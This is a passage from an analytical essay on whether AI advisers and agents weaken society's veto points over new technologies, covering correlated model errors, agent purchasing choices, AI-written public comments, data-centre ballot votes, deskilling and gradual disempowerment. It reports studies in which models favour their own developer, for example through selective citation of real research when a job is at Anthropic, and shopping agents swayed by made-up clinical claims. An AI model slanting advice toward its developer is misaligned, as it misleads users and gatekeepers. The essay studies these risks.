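A launch review is a veto point, but it is less clear whether society can count on it. Frances Kelsey, who held up thalidomide, worked for the government, not for the company seeking approval. A reviewer at Meta works under the same chief executive as the product manager whose launch she blocks. The company can overrule her, judge her on how quickly she approves products, or abolish her job. Its reviews will most reliably stop products that threaten the company itself.

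A company's interests overlap with the public's because lawsuits, scandals and lost customers are expensive. Its internal reviewers also learn about a product months before anyone outside does. If they refuse a launch, the product is withheld everywhere, whereas a national regulator can block it only in its own country. Outside gatekeepers don't review most software before launch, so without internal review the public would have no protection from it until after release.

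Laws can make companies answer to outsiders for their reviews. Meta must conduct privacy reviews, and its chief executive takes a personal risk if he falsely certifies compliance. In the internal documents that NPR saw, Meta left decisions about products and data in the European Union to its headquarters in Ireland, perhaps because European law is stricter. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, studied the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and note that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold the companies accountable.

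A company's review works as a veto for society to the extent that outsiders can require it, find out what the company rejected and punish the company for skipping it. Meta's privacy reviews largely meet these conditions, although the lists of decisions are not public. Its American reviews for misinformation do not, because the FTC order doesn't cover them and Meta could end them at any time.

OpenAI's release reviews are somewhere in between. The company published a separate governance framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, but the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so they can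 evaluate models before release.

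## When many gatekeepers consult the same AI

Besides the launch review, a standards committee, a medical regulator and a health service also examine the heart patch. Any of them could stop it, and each may catch a flaw that the others missed. This protection depends on the gatekeepers making different mistakes. If they all ask the same AI system what is wrong with the patch, they may all miss the same flaw, even if the system finds flaws more often than any of them would alone.

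### Five gatekeepers and one adviser

Economists call an organisation a hierarchy if it approves a project only when every member agrees, and a polyarchy if one member's approval is enough, according to *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026). Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared the two in 1986 and found that hierarchies reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026). A series of gatekeepers who can each veto a project is a hierarchy in this sense, even if none of them is another's boss.

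An invented example shows what a shared adviser does to such a series. Five gatekeepers review a product with a serious flaw. Each notices the flaw with probability 0.3, and any of them can stop the product. If their errors are independent, so that one person's oversight tells us nothing about another's, the chance that somebody stops the product is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

If an AI adviser notices such flaws with probability 0.6 and all five gatekeepers simply follow it, they stop the product with probability 0.6. Each gatekeeper is now twice as likely to catch a serious flaw, but the group is less likely to stop the product than before. The AI would have to notice about 83 per cent of serious flaws to match the five gatekeepers working separately without it.

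Independence has a cost when the product is good. If each gatekeeper wrongly objects to a good product 10 per cent of the time, the chance that five independent gatekeepers block it is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

A shared adviser with the same error rate would block a good product only 10 per cent of the time. Suppose 10 of every 100 products have a serious flaw. The independent gatekeepers stop about eight of these and block 37 of the 90 good ones, while the shared adviser stops six and blocks nine. The independent gatekeepers therefore stop 2.3 more flawed products but also block 28 more good ones. They are the better choice only if releasing a seriously flawed product does at least twelve times as much harm as blocking a good one. That is easily true of a drug like thalidomide but probably not of a clumsy data format.

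People rarely follow advice every time. Suppose each gatekeeper follows the AI on a random share of products and decides alone on the rest.

| How often each gatekeeper follows the AI | Flawed products stopped | Good products blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 83% | 41% |
| 20% of the time | 87% | 39% |
| 50% | 82% | 30% |
| 80% | 71% | 19% |
| Always | 60% | 10% |

Relying on the AI a little improves both figures, because the AI works like an extra reviewer. Gatekeepers stop fewer flawed products than they would unaided only if they follow the AI more than about 45 per cent of the time.

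These sums hold only if all five gatekeepers look for the same flaw and their own errors are independent. Real gatekeepers often read the same trial report from the same company, so they would miss some flaws together even without AI. They also check different things. The standards committee checks the patch's encryption and the regulator checks whether it burns the skin, so an adviser that is bad at spotting burns might do no harm when it advises the committee. And a company can often fix a blocked product and apply again, so a wrong refusal does less harm than the example implies.

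### Whether AI systems make the same mistakes

The gatekeepers could each use a different AI system, but AI systems do not fail independently. If they did, five systems that each noticed 60 per cent of flaws would together catch 99 per cent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to measure how often models make the same errors. On one, where 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Among 349 models on the other leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Faulty questions may explain part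 of this agreement. If the official answer is wrong, two good models will both give the right one and both be marked wrong.

A panel of AI judges can therefore be much smaller than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts that into a number of independent votes:

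9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure of independence, so they were not fully independent either, but they were much closer to it than the models.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) applies Sah and Stiglitz's theory to AI. It uses 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including reviewing code and checking solutions to maths problems. Asking the same model again was almost useless, because its errors on repeated runs were nearly identical. Among open-weight models (those anyone can download) from different families, the correlation between the underlying judgments averaged about 0.6.

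With that figure, Li and Hai's model implies that five different AI systems, each detecting 60 per cent of flaws, would together stop about 87 per cent of flawed products. If each wrongly objected to 10 per cent of good products, together they would block about 27 per cent of good products. Both results are better than those of the five unaided people in the example. If real products resemble these tests, which all had known right answers, the danger comes more from sharing one system than from using AI.

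Buying a second opinion from another company's AI may still help less than people expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 open-weight models, mostly by reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity rather than from their written answers. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly. How often two models are wrong together depends on how often each is wrong as well as on how alike they are, so a regulator may gain more by choosing an accurate second system than by choosing one just because it is different.

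*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a lone dissenting model can be valuable. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A majority vote discards that dissent, whereas a system of vetoes lets a single objection block a product. But nobody knows beforehand which dissenter is right, and acting on every objection would block many good products.

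Shared errors also matter only if people adopt them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes everybody wrong in the same direction. Spiro then tested whether human forecasts on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out had moved towards the models' answers, and found no sign of this after allowing for people and models both moving towards the truth. The test would probably have missed a small effect. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. The experts in the farming experiment, who worked with an agent throughout, adopted its preferences far more readily.

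### What agents build with and buy

Some AI agents make adoption choices themselves. If a programmer asks a coding agent to add payments to a website without naming a payment service, the agent picks one and installs it. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 requests that named no tools, using three models. According to Amplifying's *Tech Directory*, which lists the results, the agent picked Stripe 64 of the 70 times it chose a payment service, and GitHub Actions 152 of the 162 times it chose a tool for testing and releasing code.

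Across the whole study, the agent wrote the feature itself more often than it picked any single tool, even one from a big supplier. It did so at least sometimes in 12 of the 20 categories. According to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, the newer Claude Fable chooses outside tools even less often. A small toolmaker could therefore lose a customer who has never heard of its product, because the agent built a substitute without mentioning that the product was for sale.

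Other evidence suggests that switching agents would not always change the outcome. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), each model used only 32 to 39 Python libraries, or packages of ready-made code, across hundreds of tasks, and the models preferred established ones. *BiasBusters* (2025) offered models several online services that did the same job, and found that GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and a large Qwen model tended to favour the same ones. Developers also have a reason to accept such defaults. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) examined 170 libraries and found that AI can write much better code with one library than with another of similar function and popularity. A new library may then have few users partly because AI handles it badly, which leaves little code for AI to learn from and may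 keep its performance poor.

The best evidence against a general convergence comes from finished work. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 submissions to programming contests on the site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number to make random choices, and programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. By May 2026, 91.9 per cent of the programs that set such a number used 42, and the share had grown about three times as fast since ChatGPT's release as before it. Variable names and routine data handling also became more alike. But Burtch found no significant narrowing in how contestants approached the problems. He suggests that people still chose the method themselves and left the details to the AI. Contestants also have a motive to differ that most hospitals and households lack, because they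 win by being different.

Shopping agents show what happens when people leave the main choice to the AI. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and asked three models to choose among eight products in each category for a typical person. Some brands of stapler never sold. The models' choices also differed, with Claude Sonnet 4 picking one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 25 per cent. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised a product's chance of selection from 10 per cent to between 20 and 43 per cent, depending on the model.

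Agents can react to such cues much more strongly than people do. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials. For most models, a higher customer rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 30 to 80 percentage points, far more than for human shoppers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, so a seller could gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better product.

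Brand names matter most when products are otherwise alike. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, offered three models ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions, nine of them from invented brands. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But an invented brand won about half the time if its rating was just 0.075 of a star higher. It could also win without being better, since adding persuasive text such as made-up clinical evidence to its description raised its success rate from about 4 to 73 per cent. A medical regulator would ask to see the trial behind such a claim, but a household's shopping agent may be the only one that ever reads it.

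### Whether AI advisers favour AI products

An AI adviser that tends to favour AI products would weaken refusals of AI in particular. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) put 100 requests for advice to 11 models, such as for the five best fields to study or sectors to invest in. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists and usually came first. That may be good advice, and the phrase "right now" in the requests probably encouraged fashionable answers.

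The salary test is stronger because it compares the models' estimates with official figures. The models overestimated pay by 11.0 per cent for jobs in AI and by 3.5 per cent for closely matched jobs outside it. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10 per cent, although the real difference in pay was under 3 per cent. All 11 models overestimated pay more for AI jobs than for the others.

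A bias of this size would change the result only in close contests. In the tender described earlier, bathroom scales beat the heart patch by 82.5 points to 74.25. If the words "AI-powered" raised the patch's quality mark by 10 per cent, from 90 to 99, its total would rise to 80.55 and the scales would still win. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over from salaries to products, so this calculation is only a rough illustration.

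A model might also favour its developer. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models gave higher ratings to the job candidate or software linked to their supposed identity in 20 of 24 tests. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in newer models. They asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, while mentioning a possible investment in one company. Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic, GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini showed a slight bias against Google.

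In another test by Betley and colleagues, a user who was choosing between two jobs asked only for relevant research. When the duller job was at Anthropic, 50 per cent of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how people can make dull jobs more interesting, compared with 15 per cent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper is real and relevant, so checking the citation would not reveal the bias. To detect it, a gatekeeper would have to ask the same question about several companies and compare the answers. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, which may exaggerate the difference between Claude and other models.

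Such biases can also fade within a year or two. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) showed eight models the track records of a human expert and an algorithm and asked which to bet on. In 2024, most of the models leaned towards the algorithm even when the human had been right 90 per cent of the time and the algorithm only half. Newer models given the same test in January 2026 chose the better predictor more reliably, and the remaining bias was small and of borderline statistical significance.

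No model in these experiments had to decide whether to approve or refuse an AI product. The results give a regulator good reason to test its AI adviser for this bias, but they don't show that AI products already get easier treatment.

### From millions of choices to a few

The S-curve of diffusion depends partly on differences between buyers. If households delegate the choice to copies of one agent and tell it little about what they want, these differences stop mattering, and the curve could look more like a step. In Chu and Hou's experiments, an unknown brand won about 5 per cent of comparisons when its product was identical to the leader's, and 64 to 80 per cent when it had the smallest advantage they tested. If a product spread this way, there would be little time to learn from its first users before everyone else had bought it.

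The people who train the agent would then influence adoption more than any buyer, mostly without intending to. They choose the training data and decide which answers to reward, and one change can affect every customer at once. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, Allouah and colleagues found that sales in their mock shop shifted substantially between products, even though the products hadn't changed. The model's preference had moved from the bottom row of the page to the top.

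Refusals could spread in the same way. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if employers chose at random. Some of those applicants were unsuitable, and it is efficient for every employer to recognise that. But every health service might reject a good product for the same bad reason, such as its unusual description.

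Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using one algorithm everywhere makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere, and gives more weight to what society fails to learn. If half of all hospitals decline the patch, for instance, researchers can compare their patients with those at hospitals that bought it, but they can't do this if every hospital follows the same advice. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off even when it is more accurate than each user's alternative, a result summarised in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026).

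Competition between models limits the effect by preserving some variety, as the Fitbit figures show, though less than the number of brands suggests. The FDA and the US Transportation Department have both turned to Gemini, but they decide about different products, so they are not yet consulting it about the same decisions.

Instructions help where the user has a clear preference. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, telling agents to put price first made them much more sensitive to price, but telling them to ignore a product's position on the page made little difference. For coding agents, *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment, which has no results yet, on whether a developer's written instructions change which outside software the agent installs. Sellers will also adapt. According to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection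 in MCP?* (2026), earlier research found that rewriting a tool's description could increase its use by agents more than tenfold. That can help a newcomer break in, but it rewards sellers for how they describe a tool rather than for its quality.

Markets can also weaken agreement among AI agents. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market in which AI agents chose the carriers. On the first day, nearly all of them agreed on whom to hire. Whether the agreement lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded, since a popular carrier fills up and can charge more. A popular program, by contrast, rarely runs out, and one more copy costs almost nothing. Agents' shared preferences are therefore likely to last longest in software, where agents already make many of the choices.

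## Does the argument for a lasting loss hold?

An AI adviser that weakens one review does limited damage if somebody else catches the mistake or the agency later returns to its old methods. The conclusion that society could permanently lose its power to refuse technologies depends on five premises.

1. Veto points have prevented serious harm. Frances Kelsey's delay kept thalidomide off the American market, and Congress spared the public a loud and uneconomic airliner. Other refusals probably did more harm than good, so the premise is true only of some vetoes.
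2. AI is entering these veto points. Drug reviewers, purchasing offices and Meta's launch reviews already use it, though there is little evidence about standards committees.
3. Gatekeepers come to defer to the AI's advice. In the farming experiment, experts usually chose the option that the agent favoured. But radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight, and nobody has published a measurement of deference inside a real regulator.
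4. Nothing replaces the refusals that gatekeepers no longer make.
5. The loss is hard to reverse.

The conclusion needs all five, so it is less certain than any one of them. Someone who fully accepts the first two, and gives each of the others a 70 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold, should put the conclusion at about one in three:

0.7³ ≈ 0.34

That would still be a high risk of a permanent loss. The last two premises extend the argument from a problem at particular agencies to a lasting one for society, and there are serious objections to both.

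### Tools for objectors

A drug reviewer's mistake matters less if a rival firm, a patients' group or a court catches it. AI can make such outsiders more effective by helping them raise good objections, which used to take either expertise or money.

Anyone can comment on a planning application in England, and a service called Objector will write the comment for £45, according to eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism*. The software scans the application for possible grounds of objection and ranks them as high, medium or low impact, according to a Guardian report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the NIMBY equilibrium?* (2025). It then drafts a letter, a speech for the committee meeting and a video to influence councillors. The founders say they want to "level the playing field", and they have a point, since developers can afford planning consultants.

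English councils say they are receiving more and more AI-written planning comments, some far too long or based on invented policies and court cases. The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* partly addresses the AI systems themselves. It tells them to cite only real policies, keep comments on an application to 800–1,000 words, and not encourage automated mass submissions. A company can ignore this advice, and a planning officer may still need an hour to establish that a cited court case doesn't exist.

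Councils have started to use AI too. In a trial, a tool called PlanAI cut the time needed to summarise consultation responses from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025). RICS Land Journal mentions a trial of another tool, built by Google to help process applications, which the Financial Times presented as a way to counter the flood of AI-written objections.

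An AI system may therefore write an objection that another AI system summarises. Suppose 300 residents complain about traffic and one retired engineer points out that the drains are too small. If the summary leaves out the drains, the engineer's objection fails even though nobody rejected it. Tools like Objector give a gatekeeper more to consider, but they can't do the job of a gatekeeper who has stopped reading the objections.

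### Floods of comments

In June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles voted on rules that would set fees starting at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. According to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology, more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing such messages. Most agenda items attract a handful of comments. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

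Agency staff contacted a small sample of the senders. Of the five who replied, three said they knew nothing about the message. That is too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were genuine, and nobody has established how much of the text AI wrote. The emails may not have decided the vote. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge such rules in court, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about the cost of new appliances.

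The campaign protected an established technology against a rule that favoured a newer one. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. A resident with £45 to spend can't reach that many people, so AI may be more useful to organised interests than to their critics in raising objections.

The law doesn't require American federal agencies to weigh how many comments they get on a proposed rule. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who had to read and answer comments, say that a proposal rarely attracts 100,000 comments and that a large total can hide the few with useful information. The totals were also unreliable until recently. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a question on the official form that let anyone claim to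 represent up to 999,999 people. Newspapers reported 500,000 comments on one proposal when the true figure was about 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026.

The content of comments seems to matter. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies over ten years and used language models to match them to the rules. Where they could link a comment to a provision that the agency had changed or added, the final rule used the commenter's wording in 11 to 26 per cent of cases and made a similar point in other words in another 12 to 32 per cent. The agencies may have got some of these ideas elsewhere. But about 30 per cent of comments contained specialist knowledge, which doesn't fit the common belief that public comments are mostly noise.

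The same researchers asked five language models to comment on 558 proposed rules. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' points matched something a real commenter said. Commenters usually concentrated on a few provisions and cited evidence or their own experience, while the models made general criticisms of nearly the whole proposal. When a model and a person raised the same issue, most models agreed most often with government commenters and least often with labour unions. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model tested, which agreed with industry 68 per cent of the time and with unions 61 per cent. Newer models may do better still, and someone who gives a model detailed notes will get a more specific comment than these experiments did.

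A large number of such comments would add little information and could make the useful ones hard to find. Agencies already use software to group near-identical letters from organised campaigns, but this works less well if AI words every letter differently. At least seven federal agencies report using AI to analyse comments, so officials may see an unusual comment only if a model flags it. No one knows how many comments AI now writes, so the danger that they will exhaust agencies is plausible but not established.

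Courts remain another check. Former federal officials warn that judges may strike down rules written with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports a related concern that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend. That would help people who sue over a rule, but a drug approved after a poor review rarely leads to a lawsuit until patients have been injured.

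### The data centre votes

Voters can sometimes refuse a technology without persuading any official first. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local restrictions on data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems and other online services. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry lost all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

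Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and several others banned all data centres. One community in Wisconsin gave voters a new veto by requiring their approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Some of the votes, including several in Illinois, were only advisory.

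Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts votes in thirteen states rather than ten. She reports that a volunteer movement, Conserve Ohio, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and that all the amendments passed. Groups funded by AI investors and executives spent millions on the elections and achieved little. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause on building data centres.

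*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributes these refusals to worries about electricity costs and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger about pollution and credits Black environmental organisers who had campaigned for years. The refusals did not depend on a regulator finding that data centres were unsafe. Some voters may have asked a chatbot for advice, but they could also check electricity costs on their own bills.

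The votes disprove the fourth premise as it stands, because they show that a public vote can replace a gatekeeper's refusal. Votes work best when people can see what they are refusing. Neighbours notice a data centre because it takes up a site and makes noise, but they would not notice a heart patch that passes readings to insurers. Thalidomide looked like a harmless sleeping pill, so a public vote in 1961 would probably have approved it. Local bans also leave companies free to build elsewhere, and they do not stop a hospital or household from using AI software that runs in another state.

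A narrower version of the premise holds. Voters and campaigners can make up for lost refusals that would have rested on visible drawbacks or on values, but they are poor substitutes for a specialist who notices a technical flaw before anyone gets hurt.

### How a loss could become permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation alone is not a permanent loss, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An agency, for example, can switch off its AI adviser at any time. A loss becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence.

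Kulveit and colleagues describe how that could happen. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. These institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes, enforce laws and fight wars. Officials can refuse an order, and a government that ruins its citizens' lives loses its workers and its revenue. This dependence protects people even where elections work badly.

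The protection weakens if AI systems do most of the work. Oil states are a partial precedent, because a government that lives on oil revenue needs less tax from its citizens and can ignore them more easily. Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

The process could also reinforce itself. Students have less reason to learn a job they expect AI to take over, and employers have less reason to train people for it, so skills can decline before AI can do the whole job. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the government taxes those companies and shares out the proceeds, citizens come to depend on the government for their income, which makes the government harder to oppose.

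In drug approval, this would mean that universities train fewer toxicologists because the regulator hires fewer. Twenty years later, a minister who wanted human reviewers back would have the same legal powers as before, but she would find hardly anyone to appoint, and the companies that supply the AI system would pay much of the country's tax.

Kulveit and colleagues call such a loss "effectively irreversible", though they think people can still prevent it. Their case is mostly theoretical. No country has been through the whole process, and oil states still rely on human officials and soldiers.

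Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, asks why people would let gradual disempowerment happen. He objects that accounts of it include the feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People who lose jobs or freedoms form movements, elect different governments and go on strike. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ.

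Kulveit and colleagues answer that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. But that would take far more automation than today's agencies have, so it doesn't explain why nobody would object during the earlier steps. The data centre votes support Jedlička on this point, since opposition spread across many states within about a year despite well-funded resistance.

Differences between countries also offer protection. American doctors learned from reports in Germany what thalidomide did to babies. As long as one competent regulator still examines the original documents, others can compare their decisions with that regulator's and see what they missed. That protection would disappear if every regulator relied on similar AI systems, or if competition for investment pushed careful countries to copy quick ones.

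Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct effect was mostly short-lived, that early choices can lock societies in, and that past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee another. A bigger difficulty for his argument is that people organise against things they notice. They see an electricity bill every month, but nobody tells them about a question that a reviewer failed to ask. Reviewers are the most likely to notice such omissions. Staff at the FDA and the Transportation Department did complain to journalists about AI tools, so losing experienced staff also means losing potential critics.

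### What happens to skills

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", such as courts, universities and the press. They argue that these institutions stay useful because they can adapt, which depends on the people in them talking to each other, taking intellectual risks and challenging the way things are done. In their view, AI systems damage institutions from within by eroding expertise, short-circuiting decisions and isolating people from each other.

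The thalidomide review illustrates the feared loss, because its three specialists each noticed something different. A reviewer who asks a chatbot about absorption in animals may get a better answer than her colleague could give, but she and her colleague won't hear each other's concerns.

The argument's conclusion is much stronger than its evidence. According to the argument, the damage is part of how AI systems work, but the European Medicines Agency accepted an AI tool for reading biopsies only after seeing evidence that it helped. An agency could also use the time AI saves for more discussion between colleagues. The claim about expertise is the easiest to test, because researchers can measure whether people get worse at a task after relying on AI for it.

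The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those they did without it in the three months after.

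| Colonoscopies | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the system arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

After the doctors had got used to the AI system, they found adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred when working without it, a drop of about a fifth. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

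Lost skill may still not explain the whole drop. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random to use AI or not, and the patients or the workload may have changed in between. The last row of the table shows that even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Trials usually find that such systems raise detection, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The study also didn't test whether the doctors' detection rates recovered after a few weeks without AI.

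Judgment may fade faster than manual skill. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some or all of the automation switched off. The pilots were a little rusty but could still control the plane by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A regulator's work is much more like these tasks than like flying by hand.

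Newcomers may never acquire the skill in the first place. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with maths practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent better than the control group during practice, then 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. A version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of full answers largely avoided this harm. The harm therefore depended on how the tool worked, and findings from school students may not apply to professional reviewers.

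None of these studies shows a permanent loss. Individuals can usually relearn a skill if they have a teacher and time to practise. For an institution, money and political interest matter as much. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on new technologies for more than twenty years. The law that created the office remains in force, and members have repeatedly tried to revive it, but Congress has never restored its budget. The FDA, by contrast, rebuilt its capacity to review drugs after 1992, once companies began paying fees.

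The fifth premise is therefore plausible for particular agencies but unproven for society as a whole. An agency is most likely to recover if it acts while its experienced staff are still working, or while another country has people who can train replacements.

### Whether slow organisations are a brake

Another reply is that none of this will happen quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving fast and to transform society. But they argue that the slowness of people and organisations to change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. A new drug still needs clinical trials, however quickly an AI system discovers it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous,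 partly because of safety concerns.

If this is right, society has time to notice problems and correct them. But some of the slowness comes from gatekeepers who read documents, ask questions and wait for answers. An agency that delegates this work to AI would remove some of that delay, leaving less time to catch problems.

The heart-monitoring patch gives a rough idea of how large that part is. Suppose the trial takes 24 months, the regulator's review 10, the health service's purchase 8, and the training of nurses 18, for a total of 60. If AI cuts the review and the purchase to a tenth of their former length, the total becomes:

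24 + 1 + 0.8 + 18 ≈ 44 months

The patch would still take well over three years to reach patients, so most of the delay would remain. But the two steps that got shorter were the ones where an official could refuse. Slow diffusion gives people time to learn about a product, which helps only if someone with the power to stop it uses that time. For software that needs no trial and little training, the launch review may be most of what slows adoption, and delegating it would make a much bigger difference.

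In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that even artificial general intelligence would produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, delegation has a limit and some people would remain in the process, though that alone wouldn't give them effective authority.

Kapoor and colleagues don't want to keep everything that slows new technology down. They criticise people who treat existing organisations and professions as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. For clinical trials, they would ask which delays protect patients and whether testing could be faster.

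### Too many vetoes

Some critics go further and argue that rich countries would be better off with fewer vetoes. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls the United States a "vetocracy". In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), he builds on Tsebelis's work and argues that courts, congressional committees and interest groups have gained so many ways to block decisions that the government can hardly act for the majority. Well-organised minorities benefit most, because they have the resources to use all of them.

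In *Abundance* (2025), the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson apply this to building. They argue that rules which each had a good purpose have together made homes, railways and clean energy slow and expensive to build. In 2019, for example, New York's state legislature approved a charge for driving into central Manhattan, but drivers started paying it only in January 2025, after an environmental assessment of some 4,000 pages, several lawsuits and a last-minute pause by the governor. The charge was meant to reduce traffic and pollution, and much of the delay therefore caused the kind of harm that environmental reviews are supposed to prevent.

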